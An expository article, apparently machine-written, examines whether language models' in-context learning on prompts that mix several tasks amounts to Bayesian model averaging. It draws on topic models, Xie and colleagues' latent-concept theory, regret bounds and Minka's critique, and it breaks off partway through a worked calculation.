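# Prompts that mix several tasks, and whether in-context learning is Bayesian model averaging

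## Background: mixed prompts, latent concepts and Bayesian averaging

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the internal numbers that training has set). For any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. If the prompt is a few English words, each followed by its French translation, then the French for the next word usually becomes the likeliest continuation. The examples in such a prompt normally all illustrate one task. A mixed prompt takes its examples from two or more tasks and ends with a query that each task would answer differently:

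```
Peru → Lima
Japan → J
Norway → N
Egypt → Arabic
Kenya → Nairobi
Brazil → Portuguese
Austria →
```

Two of the six examples map a country to its capital, two to its first letter and two to its language. The mixing ratio, or the share of examples from each task, is therefore one third for each. The order is irregular because a strict rotation would reveal which task came next. "Vienna", "A" and "German" could all reasonably complete the last line, and the model assigns a probability to each before sampling. Almost all of the probability could fall on "Vienna", it could be split evenly among the three, or some could go to a continuation that fits none of the tasks.

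In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that pretrained models (those trained to predict text using a very large collection of it) often give sizeable probability to several tasks' answers at once. They named this task superposition. It is most visible in the model's final output, unlike feature superposition, which is a network's internal ability to represent several learned concepts in a single neuron.

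### Why mix the tasks

An ordinary prompt reveals little about how a model reaches its answer. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give the example prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", for which OpenAI's GPT-3 rates "Polish" the most probable continuation. They found this surprising because nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to learn from examples, and a list of unconnected people looks unlike natural text. To explain it, they assume that each text is generated from a latent concept, an unobserved variable such as a topic or a task. To predict the next word of a document well, a model has to infer from the earlier words what sort of document it is. On this account, in-context learning is the same inference applied to a prompt.

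The Curie prompt is a weak test of that explanation, because a model that uses only the most likely task and a model that averages over all the plausible ones would both answer "Polish". A mixed prompt gives evidence for several tasks, so the answer depends on how the model weighs them.

Sometimes the competition arises by accident. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines a prompt that pairs Siri with Apple, pairs the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, and then asks about the Bluesmobile. The intended task is to name a product's producer, but the missile example fits "name the product's country" just as well. According to the paper, prompts like this also activate the country task, which dilutes the signal for the producer task and pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

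Deliberately mixed prompts have the further advantage that their examples can conflict with one another without contradicting what the model learned in pretraining. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) separates these two kinds of conflict. The country prompt is a mild case of conflict among examples, because every line in it is true and the lines differ only in which question they answer.

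### Updating and predicting with two coins

An example with two coins shows all the elementary probability that the Bayesian account uses. A box holds a fair coin, which lands heads half the time, and a bent coin, which lands heads three-quarters of the time. Someone takes out one coin at random and tosses it, and it lands heads. Which coin is it, and how likely is the same coin to land heads on the next toss?

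Bayes' rule answers the first question. For a hypothesis $H$ and data $D$,

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}.$$

$P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. $P(D \mid H)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. $P(H \mid D)$ is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data. The denominator only rescales the results so that they add up to one.

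| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of heads | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Bent coin | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.6 |

To answer the second question, we weight each coin's probability of heads by that coin's posterior and add the results: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65. This is the posterior predictive probability. In *Bayesian Updating*, Orloff and Bloom (2014) teach the idea with three coins and warn students not to confuse the probabilities of hypotheses (priors and posteriors) with the probabilities of future data (predictive probabilities). The distinction matters for language models because an experimenter can read the predictive probabilities directly from the output but has to infer any posterior behind them.

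The 65 percent figure comes from not knowing which coin is on the table, since no coin in the box lands heads at that rate. More tosses reduce this uncertainty. Each further head multiplies the odds that the coin is bent by 1.5 (0.75 divided by 0.5). After ten heads in a row, the posterior probability that the coin is bent is about 0.98, and the predicted probability of heads is 0.746, close to the 0.75 that someone who knew the coin was bent would predict.

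Statisticians call this procedure Bayesian model averaging (BMA) when the hypotheses are whole statistical models. Fragoso and Louzada (2015) give a general formula that averages all the models' predictions, weighting each by that model's posterior probability. The usual alternative is to pick the best model and treat it as if it had produced the data. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) object in *Bayesian model averaging* that this ignores the uncertainty in the choice of model and makes the conclusions over-confident.

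BMA assumes that a single hypothesis generated all the data, just as the coin story assumes that the same coin produced every toss. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, therefore describes BMA as "soft model selection", a way of handling uncertainty about which hypothesis that was.

### The claim under test

Put tasks in place of coins and the claim about language models is

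$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\; P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The left-hand side is the probability the model computes for each possible output after the prompt. On the right, $P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})$ is the probability the output would have if the model were doing only that task on the query, and $P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$ is the posterior probability that the prompt specifies that task. Xie and colleagues write the same formula as an integral over latent concepts. It holds exactly within their theory because they assume the model has fitted its pretraining distribution perfectly. Xiong and colleagues use "≈" instead of the equals sign and call the formula an over-simplification of how a language model operates.

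In the country prompt, a model doing only the capital task would give "Vienna" a probability close to one, and a model doing only the letter task or the language task would give it almost none. Two of the three terms in the formula are therefore close to zero, and the probability of "Vienna" is roughly the posterior probability of the capital task. If the account is right, the probabilities of the answers to a mixed prompt approximate the posterior over tasks. This is harder to interpret when the model is bad at one of the tasks, because a low probability on that task's answer might mean that the task has little weight, or only that the model often gets it wrong.

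On its own, the formula rules out very little, because weights can be found afterwards to reproduce whatever probabilities a model gives to "Vienna", "A" and "German". It becomes testable when the weights have to come from Bayes' rule, with a prior that the model acquired in pretraining and a likelihood for the examples in the prompt. Bayes' rule then determines how much the weights should change when the examples change, and the model's predictions may not match. But calculating the likelihood of a mixed prompt requires an assumption about how the text was generated, such as whether a single task produced all six lines or each line had its own task.

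### One topic or several

Statisticians faced the same question when studying documents. A topic model describes probabilistically how the words in a collection of texts were generated. Each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. For example, a topic about music gives high probability to "opera" and "band", and a topic about finance to "profit" and "shares". The topics are latent, meaning that a reader sees only the words.

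The simpler kind of topic model allows one topic per document. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, discuss it under the name "mixture of unigrams". To generate a document, draw a topic $z$ once and then draw all $N$ words independently from that topic:

$$p(\text{document}) = \sum_{z} p(z) \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(w_n \mid z).$$

Their own model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), lets a document mix topics. It first draws a list of proportions $\theta$ for the document, say 60 percent music and 40 percent schools, from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to one. Then it draws a fresh topic for every word according to those proportions, and the word from that topic:

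$$p(\text{document}) = \int p(\theta) \prod_{n=1}^{N} \Big( \sum_{z_n} p(z_n \mid \theta)\, p(w_n \mid z_n) \Big)\, d\theta.$$

The two formulas differ mainly in where they sum over topics. The first sums outside the product, so one topic has to account for every word, while the second sums inside it, so each word may come from a different topic. Blei and colleagues judged the one-topic assumption often too limiting for a large collection, and removing it added only one parameter.

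A news story shows why modeling real text requires the second kind. In a shorter conference version of the work, Blei, Ng and Jordan fitted 100 topics to a collection of news articles and examined a report that the Hearst Foundation was giving $1.25 million to Lincoln Center, the Metropolitan Opera, the New York Philharmonic and the Juilliard School. LDA attributed most of the article to two topics, school policy and music, with smaller contributions from education, finance and health. A one-topic model would have had to assign the whole article to a single topic.

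The two kinds of model also respond differently to more text. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, study in-context learning with a topic model of the one-topic kind, in which a document picks one of $D$ topics and takes all its tokens from it. The best possible prediction for a reader who knows the topics is

$$\mathbf{q}_t = \sum_{z=1}^{D} \gamma_t(z)\,\mathbf{p}_z,$$

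where $\mathbf{p}_z$ is the word distribution of topic $z$ and $\gamma_t(z)$ its posterior after $t$ tokens. This is the weighted sum over tasks again, with topics in place of tasks. Each new token multiplies another factor into the posterior, as each new head did with the coins. The weight on any wrong topic therefore shrinks exponentially as the document grows, and a context whose length is of the order of the logarithm of $D$ is enough to single out the right one. Under LDA, a longer document only makes the estimate of the proportions more exact. An article that is half about schools and half about music stays half and half however long it runs.

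Examples in a prompt correspond to words in LDA, and tasks correspond to topics. Single-concept averaging is BMA under the assumption that one concept generated the whole prompt, as in Xie and colleagues' theory. A per-example mixture lets each example come from a different concept, in unknown proportions, as LDA does with words. Both are Bayesian, but they can predict very different probabilities for the same mixed prompt. A report that a model "averages over tasks" could mean either, and much of the disagreement about mixed prompts depends on which one is meant.

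### Kinds of evidence

To test the Bayesian account, some researchers have proved that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can compute a weighted combination of several tasks' answers. Such a proof shows that suitable network weights exist, but not that training finds them. Others give mixed prompts to pretrained models and measure the output probabilities. These experiments measure the behaviour that needs explaining, but nobody can specify the prior a model has learned from its pretraining text, so nobody can calculate the correct posterior exactly.

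Small transformers trained on artificial data avoid this difficulty, because the experimenter chooses the tasks and their frequencies and can therefore calculate the right answer. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) argues for such tests on the grounds that earlier work had shown that transformers can implement learning algorithms, but not whether the resulting inference matches the Bayesian posterior numerically. However, a result for a small network on artificial tasks may not hold for a large model trained on ordinary text.

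A fourth line of work studies what happens to task vectors when a prompt mixes tasks. Task vectors are directions in a model's internal activations that encode the task the model infers from the prompt.

The last kind of test checks whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another, as a Bayesian's must be. One requirement is the martingale property, which means that the prediction a Bayesian learner expects to make after seeing more data must equal the prediction it makes now. In the coin example, the probability of heads before any toss is 0.625. A head would raise the prediction for the next toss to 0.65, and a tail would lower it to about 0.583. The average of these two predictions, weighted by the probabilities of heads (0.625) and tails (0.375), is 0.625. The property holds for any prior, so an experimenter can test a pretrained model for it without knowing the model's prior.

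## The theory that in-context learning infers a latent concept

Xie and colleagues built a mathematical model of the idea that a network infers what kind of document it is reading, and proved a theorem about it. Three later papers loosened their assumptions, applied the idea to real language models, or calculated how large the errors can be. All four papers specify a process that generates pretraining text, assume that a network has learned the resulting distribution well, and work out what the network would predict after a prompt.

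### Documents from hidden Markov models

In a hidden Markov model, a chain of hidden states runs behind the visible tokens. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one, and each state emits a token. For Xie and colleagues, a latent concept is a table of transition probabilities between the hidden states. A biography concept, for instance, makes a name likely to lead to a nationality, and a nationality to an occupation. To generate a document, draw a concept $\theta$ from a prior and run its hidden Markov model for $T$ tokens:

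$$p(o_1,\dots,o_T) = \int p(o_1,\dots,o_T \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

This is a topic model of the one-topic kind, except that word order now matters.

A prompt consists of $n$ examples and a query, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. All the examples come from the same concept, $\theta^*$. Each example has $k$ tokens. The last token is the output ("German"), and the others are the input ("Albert Einstein was").

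Such a prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which is improbable in the pretraining data, where a biography moves on from the nationality to the occupation. The standard theorems on when a posterior converges to the truth usually assume independent observations from the distribution being modelled, and these prompts violate both conditions. Most of the mathematics in the paper goes into proving that the posterior converges to $\theta^*$ anyway.

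### Why the posterior concentrates

The proof compares each concept's posterior weight with that of the true one:

$$\frac{P(\theta \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\theta^* \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\; e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}, \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}.$$

Here $r_n(\theta)$ is the average evidence per example favoring $\theta$ over $\theta^*$. If it converges to a negative number, the weight of $\theta$ shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

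With coins, the likelihoods of separate tosses simply multiply. Examples in a prompt are not independent under a hidden Markov model, because the hidden state at the end of one example affects the start of the next. Xie and colleagues get around this with assumptions about the delimiter. Only certain hidden states emit it, those states emit nothing else, and no concept makes it much more likely than another does. The likelihood of the prompt then splits approximately into one factor per example, with a bounded error for each. For a long prompt this gives

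$$r_n(\theta) \;<\; -\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\|\theta) \;+\; \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}_j$ measures how much worse, on average, $\theta$ predicts the $j$-th token of an example than the distribution that generated the prompt does. The two error terms bound the error from the unnatural joins, where one term covers the way examples begin and the other covers the delimiters. The concept $\theta^*$ is distinguishable if, for every other concept $\theta$, the sum of the divergences exceeds the sum of the two error terms.

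Suppose that each token supplies 0.2 units of evidence against some wrong concept and that the error terms add up to 1.5. Five-token examples supply only 1.0 units each, so the condition fails. Ten-token examples supply 2.0, leaving a surplus of 0.5 per example. After 20 of these, the relative weight of the wrong concept shrinks by a factor of roughly $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Longer examples therefore help, and the evidence comes from the inputs as well as the outputs.

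If $\theta^*$ is distinguishable, then with enough examples the model's most probable answer is also the most probable answer under $\theta^*$, though the probabilities themselves may differ. The theorem requires that $\theta^*$ was one of the pretraining concepts and that the network fits the pretraining distribution exactly.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If a concept fails it, that concept's predictions must be fairly close to those of $\theta^*$, so confusing the two adds limited error. Under additional assumptions, Xie and colleagues show that this excess error falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

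### The GINC experiments

The theorem assumes a perfect fit, which trained networks only approximate. To test whether its predictions still hold for such networks, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC. Each hidden state combines one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a fixed table maps each combination to a token. The entity (say, Einstein) stays the same from one token to the next with probability at least 0.9, while the concept determines how the property changes. Five concepts generated 1,000 documents with about ten million tokens in total. The prompts had up to 64 examples of three to ten tokens each.

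The researchers trained transformers of three sizes and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts. The table gives the results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts of 64 examples, each ten tokens long. The loss measures how poorly each network predicts unseen documents.

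| Network | Loss on documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The two larger transformers predict documents equally well but perform differently on prompts, and the LSTM does better on prompts than both despite a slightly higher loss. The theory can't explain these differences because it derives everything from the pretraining distribution. One likely reason for them is that prompts are improbable documents, so networks can make very similar predictions on ordinary documents and still differ on prompts. If so, a good fit to pretraining text is weak evidence about what a model will do with a mixed prompt, which is probably even more unusual.

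Three changes stopped the four-layer transformer from learning in context. When all its pretraining documents came from a single concept, extra examples did not improve its performance. It also failed after pretraining on random transitions, so exposure to every pair of neighbouring tokens is not enough. Finally, a normally trained network failed on prompts from five concepts absent from pretraining, which fits the theorem's requirement that $\theta^*$ be among the pretraining concepts.

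Other results are harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orders of each. Accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. An exact Bayesian calculation could also depend somewhat on order here, since the examples are not independent, but nothing in the theory predicts swings of that size. In a version with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, the first few examples lowered accuracy below its level with no examples, and it recovered only as more were added. The researchers suggest that the unnatural structure of the prompt is distracting at first.

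They also ran a small test on GPT-3 using LAMBADA, a passage-completion benchmark. Accuracy was 70.7 percent with five long examples and 69.8 percent with five short ones. Repeating the short examples to match the length of the long ones gave 69.6 percent, so length alone did not help. The direction of the effect agrees with the theory, but the gain is under one percentage point.

Like the Curie prompt, each GINC prompt came from a single concept, so accuracy on them cannot separate averaging from picking the likeliest concept.

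### Concept tokens in real language models

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, dropped the hidden Markov models and treated a language model as an implicit topic model. Their central assumption is that the concept captures everything in the examples that matters for the answer:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{examples}, \text{query}) = \int P(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{query})\;P(\theta \mid \text{examples}, \text{query})\,d\theta.$$

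The examples appear only in the second factor. They help to identify the concept and contribute nothing else.

Wang and colleagues prove that a classifier of this kind can never be more accurate than one that knows the right concept. They also claim that it can be equally accurate only if the posterior puts all its weight on that concept. This second claim is too strong, because a classifier outputs only its top answer, and a posterior of 0.9 on the right concept will usually produce the same top answer as a posterior of 1. The practical advice, which is to choose examples that make the right concept as probable as possible, does not depend on the exact claim.

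To follow it, they needed to estimate how strongly an example points to a task. They added ten new tokens per task to the vocabulary of GPT2-large, a model with 774 million parameters. They then trained only the embeddings of these concept tokens, so that placing the tokens in front of an input made the correct label more likely. For some tasks, such as judging sentiment, they instead trained the tokens to help predict the text from the label, reasoning that people have an opinion before they write a review.

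Next they placed each of 100 candidate examples before the model and measured the probability that the task's concept tokens would follow, relative to the concept tokens of other tasks. If the examples are independent and all concepts start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta \mid \text{examples}) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\theta \mid \text{example}_i),$$

so the best set simply consists of the highest-scoring examples. Wang and colleagues took the top four and used the same four in prompts for other models.

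They tested this on eight text-classification datasets with eight models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Average accuracy was 12.5 percent higher, in relative terms, with the selected examples than with random ones. For GPT2-large itself, average accuracy was 57.4 percent with random examples, 59.7 percent with examples similar to the query and 64.8 percent with the selected ones. On a dataset of hate speech about religion, however, the same model was more accurate with similar examples (84.4 percent) than with those selected using the concept tokens (76.6 percent).

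A control experiment replaced the learned concept tokens with random words. The gain disappeared, so it came from the learned tokens and not from the selection procedure itself. With examples selected by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, that model's accuracy on 200 school-level mathematics problems rose from 11.4 to 19.3 percent, and ChatGPT's rose from 76.5 to 81.2 percent, a gain of about nine problems.

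The experiment extended the latent-concept idea beyond synthetic data, though the models it used are now several generations old. It indicates that a model's own probabilities contain usable information about which task an example illustrates. It is much weaker evidence that the model averages over tasks, because clearer examples would also help a model that commits to the single most likely task, or one that learns from examples in a way unrelated to Bayes' rule.

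### Why a perfectly pretrained model averages

*What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) derives BMA from a more general description of the data. Example $i$ has an input $c_i$ and a response $r_i$, which depends on the input, random noise and a hidden variable $h_i$. A concept $z$ governs how the hidden variable changes from one example to the next. If $h_i$ is the hidden state of a Markov chain, this becomes the model of Xie and colleagues. If $h_i$ always equals $z$, the concept affects every response directly.

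Pretraining sequences come from concepts drawn at random from a prior. A perfectly pretrained network has learned the exact probability of the next response given everything before it. We write $S_t$ for the first $t$ examples and $c_{t+1}$ for the query.

1. The response depends on the past only through the current hidden variable, so average over its possible values:

$$P(r_{t+1} \mid S_t, c_{t+1}) = \int P(r_{t+1} \mid c_{t+1}, h)\,P(h \mid S_t)\,dh.$$

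2. The distribution of that hidden variable depends on the unknown concept, so average over concepts as well:

$$P(h \mid S_t) = \int P(h \mid S_t, z)\,P(z \mid S_t)\,dz.$$

3. Substitute this into the first line and carry out the integral over $h$:

$$P(r_{t+1} \mid S_t, c_{t+1}) = \int P(r_{t+1} \mid S_t, c_{t+1}, z)\,P(z \mid S_t)\,dz.$$

The last line is BMA. Its posterior depends only on the completed examples, so the derivation assumes that the query provides no further evidence about the concept.

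Nothing in these steps refers to transformers, or to any procedure inside the network. An LSTM, or an enormous lookup table, would satisfy the same equation if its probabilities were exact. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as showing that language models implement BMA, but on its own it shows only that their outputs would match those of BMA after perfect pretraining. (They separately construct a form of attention that computes the average in a special case.)

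They also bound the model's regret, which measures how much it loses by not knowing the concept in advance. Regret is the difference, per example, between the log-probability of the observed responses under the best single concept, chosen after seeing all the responses, and their log-probability under the model.

The bound follows from a short argument. Multiply the model's probabilities for the successive responses. By Bayes' rule, the product equals the average over concepts of the probability that each gives to the entire sequence:

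$$\prod_{i=1}^{t} P(r_i \mid S_{i-1}, c_i) \;=\; \sum_{z} P(z) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(r_i \mid S_{i-1}, c_i, z).$$

All the terms on the right are positive, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. Take the term for the best concept, take logarithms and divide by $t$. The regret is then at most

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(z)},$$

or $(\log |\mathcal{Z}|)/t$ if there are $|\mathcal{Z}|$ equally likely concepts. With 1,000 concepts the regret is at most 0.69 per example after ten examples and 0.069 after a hundred. Rare concepts take longer to learn because the model starts with less weight on them.

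For a network with imperfect pretraining, Zhang and colleagues add a term for the pretraining error. They multiply this term by $\kappa$, an upper bound on how many times more common any prompt is in use than in pretraining. The guarantee weakens as $\kappa$ grows, because a network may predict badly on text it has hardly ever seen.

### Separating the network's error from unavoidable uncertainty

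Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, ask where the remaining errors come from. They study regression, in which each example pairs an input with a number and the model has to predict the number for a new input. They generate each prompt by drawing a task family, such as linear functions, and then drawing one function from that family. They use this function, with some noise, for every example and for the query.

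For squared error, the best possible prediction is the posterior mean, which is the average of all the functions' values at the query, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Let $f$ be the true value at the query, $M$ the network's prediction and $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ the posterior mean. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-M)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M-M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid \text{prompt})\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}.$$

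There is no third term because the true value's deviations from the posterior mean average to zero. Better training can shrink the Bayes gap, but no network can reduce the posterior variance, which reflects what the prompt leaves uncertain and falls only with more examples in the prompt.

Wakayama and Suzuki bound the Bayes gap for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is

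$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of pretraining prompts, $p$ their length, $m$ the number of features the network computes, $d$ the number of dimensions in an example and $\alpha$ a measure of how smoothly the best prediction varies. More features allow a closer approximation but need more data. In experiments with a standard GPT-2-style network, a formula with both $N$ and $p$ accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the measured gap, while formulas with only one of them accounted for 3 percent or less.

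The posterior variance includes uncertainty about which family the task belongs to. Suppose there are $T$ families, the true one has prior probability $a$, and function values never exceed $B$ in size. After $k$ examples, not knowing the family adds at most

$$5B^2\left(\frac{1-a}{a}\,e^{-Dk/2} + (T-1)\,e^{-Ck}\right)$$

to the error that the true family's own difficulty accounts for. $D$ is the least evidence that an average example provides against a wrong family, and $C$ is a positive constant that also depends on how noisy the evidence is. Both terms shrink exponentially with $k$.

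The researchers also compared a trained network with the exact Bayesian answer. Their first experiment used two families of functions, one linear and one that first passes the inputs through an S-shaped curve. After three or four examples, the network did almost as well as a predictor that was given the correct family. The regression weights were centred on 3 in one family and −3 in the other, which probably made the families easy to tell apart.

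A harder experiment with three families gave these average squared errors at the lowest noise level:

| Examples | Network | Exact Bayes | Exact Bayes, family known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |

By the identity above, the second column minus the third estimates the Bayes gap, which falls from about 1.1 to about 0.05. The posterior probability of the wrong families averaged 6.7 percent after three examples and 0.1 percent after five. But the exact Bayesian error after five examples was still eight times what it would have been if the family were known, so a little remaining uncertainty can greatly increase the error when the families' predictions are far apart.

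This experiment is the most direct comparison of a network with Bayesian averaging in the four papers, because it checks the network's predictions against an exact calculation. Each prompt contains a single function.

### Whether the proofs cover a mixed prompt

In all four theories, the concept is drawn once for the whole prompt. Wakayama and Suzuki use "task mixtures" to mean that different prompts come from different families, and each of their prompts comes from only one.

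Xie and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates by comparing every concept with $\theta^*$, the one that generated all the examples. The country prompt, which mixes capitals, first letters and languages, has no such concept. Their theory allows the posterior to remain spread over several concepts only if those concepts are too similar for the examples to distinguish, and they then give similar answers. The tasks in a mixed prompt, however, are easy to tell apart and give different answers to the query.

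Wakayama and Suzuki's exponential bound fails for a related reason. It requires each new example, on average, to be evidence against every wrong family, regardless of the earlier examples. In a prompt that alternates between two tasks, each example is evidence for the task that the previous example counted against. Their division of the error into two parts would still hold, because it holds for any source of data, but someone would have to derive the posterior mean for mixed prompts. Wang and colleagues' theorem does not apply either, because it measures accuracy against the best classifier for one given task.

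The BMA identity of Zhang and colleagues applies more widely. It only rearranges conditional probabilities, so it holds for any prompt with nonzero probability under their pretraining distribution. This may include prompts that mix tasks, but the identity does not determine how the posterior divides its weight among the tasks.

Their regret bound also holds, because its proof does not depend on how the responses arose. But the bound compares the model's loss with that of the best single concept, which may predict a mixed prompt poorly. For example, a prompt might contain 100 examples, half from task A and half from task B, when the only two concepts are "always A" and "always B". Each concept gives its own task's answer a probability of 0.99 and the other task's answer 0.01. If the loss on a response is the negative logarithm of its probability, either concept has an average loss of about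 2.31, nearly all of it from the 50 examples it gets wrong. Giving each answer a probability of one half would reduce the average loss to 0.69.

The bound guarantees that the loss of BMA over the two concepts is at most slightly more than 2.31. The loss also cannot be less than 2.31, because an average over concepts is never larger than its largest term. Single-concept averaging can therefore satisfy the regret bound and still predict the successive answers in a mixed prompt very badly.

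The framework does allow a better predictor. Each example has its own hidden variable $h_i$, and the concept $z$ only governs how these variables behave. If $h_i$ is the task of example $i$ and $z$ is the proportions in which the tasks occur, the result is a per-example mixture like latent Dirichlet allocation. Zhang and colleagues do not list this among their special cases, but their derivation applies to it unchanged. The predictor would then average over possible proportions instead of single tasks, and the prompt would provide evidence about the proportions.

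Pretraining could produce such a predictor only if the training text included documents that switch between tasks in this way. If such documents were rare, $\kappa$ would be large, and the guarantee for an imperfectly trained network would allow large errors on mixed prompts.

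## What Bayesian averaging predicts for a mixed prompt

The examples in a mixed prompt come from more than one task, so a learner that averages over single tasks does not have the true hypothesis among its candidates. Machine-learning researchers had the same problem when they used Bayesian model averaging to combine classifiers.

### Why the weights collapse

In 2000 Pedro Domingos compared BMA with other ways of combining decision trees, which classify an item by applying a series of tests to it. If combining trees helps because nobody knows which tree is right, BMA should do best. *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* (Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, 2011) gives his average accuracies over 26 data sets: 76.89 percent for a single tree, 76.55 percent for BMA, and 78.68 percent for bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives every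 tree one vote.

Minka wrote his note on BMA in reply to this result, which did not surprise him. BMA's weights represent only uncertainty about which single hypothesis is true, so more data shifts the weight onto one hypothesis even when a combination would predict better.

Minka's example uses three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them and to class "x" otherwise. The learner has three hypotheses, one per circle, each of which assigns "o" to the points inside its circle. An equal vote among the three classifies every point correctly. But the circles are not quite symmetrically placed, and the topmost one fits the data slightly better. As the training set grows, BMA shifts its weight to that circle and becomes less accurate. He says this would happen eventually even if the hypotheses had error rates of 20 percent and 19.99 percent.

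According to *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019), BMA is optimal when one of the candidate models is true. When none is, BMA almost always ends up giving all its weight to the model closest to the truth, even if others are nearly as close.

The collapse can be fast. A common way to apply BMA to classifiers assumes that each label is wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$. A classifier $h$ that gets $r$ of $n$ examples right then has the weight

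$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(h)\,(1-\varepsilon)^{r}\,\varepsilon^{\,n-r}.$$

Monteith and colleagues compare a classifier that gets 95 of 100 examples right with one that gets 94 right, using each one's own error rate for $\varepsilon$. Bayesian averaging gives the first 17 times the weight of the second. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar behaviour in prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where one model received nearly all the probability although the models did not differ greatly on other measures of fit.

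### Averaging over combinations

Minka's remedy keeps Bayes' rule but changes the list of hypotheses. The learner assumes that a weighted combination of the circles generated the labels, rather than a single circle, and averages over the possible weightings. With more data, the posterior concentrates on the best weighting, which in his example is the equal vote.

Monteith and colleagues tried this with ten decision trees. They gave each tree a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, giving $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ weightings, and treated each weighting as a hypothesis with the same prior. They applied the noise formula above to whole weightings. This method averaged 83.93 percent accuracy over 50 data sets. BMA over single trees averaged 81.64 percent, one tree 82.37, bagging 82.79 and boosting 83.62 (boosting trains later trees mainly on the examples that earlier ones got wrong).

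The new method's advantage over BMA is statistically significant, but three data sets account for more than half of the difference in the averages. On one of them, about yeast, BMA scored 31.2 percent, while a single tree scored 56.0 percent. The new method's small lead over boosting is not significant. The experiment is better evidence for Minka's diagnosis of BMA than for the new method as the best way to combine trees.

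In *Bayesian hypothesis testing as a mixture estimation model*, Kamary, Mengersen and colleagues (2014) make a related change to the comparison of two statistical models. They treat each observation as coming from the first model with probability $\alpha$ and from the second with probability $1-\alpha$, and estimate $\alpha$. The estimate measures what proportion of the data supports the first model. They warn that it cannot replace the posterior probability that the first model is true.

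This is the per-example mixture, with tasks in place of models and examples in place of observations. If each of a language model's hypotheses is a single task, its posterior weight should concentrate on one task even when the prompt mixes several. If the hypotheses are instead proportions of tasks, its prediction should settle near the prompt's mixing ratio.

### Twelve examples of one task and eight of another

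The calculations from here on are original unless a source is named. They use only Bayes' rule and, at the end, a standard theorem about urns.

Suppose tasks A and B are equally likely in advance. An example of either task has a 5 percent chance of looking like the other task, and so does the answer to the query. The prompt contains 12 examples that look like A and 8 that look like B.

Under single-concept averaging, one task has to account for all 20. Task A explains 12 of them as normal and 8 as noise, while task B does the reverse:

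$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{prompt})}{P(B \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{0.95^{12}\times 0.05^{8}}{0.05^{12}\times 0.95^{8}} = 19^{4} = 130{,}321.$$

The posterior probability of task A is 99.9992 percent. The probability of A's answer is about 95 percent, the maximum possible, because A produces the other answer 5 percent of the time.

A per-example mixture assumes that each example came from A with an unknown probability $\theta$. Let every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 be equally likely in advance. Leaving out the noise, the probability of A's answer is the average of $\theta$ under its posterior:

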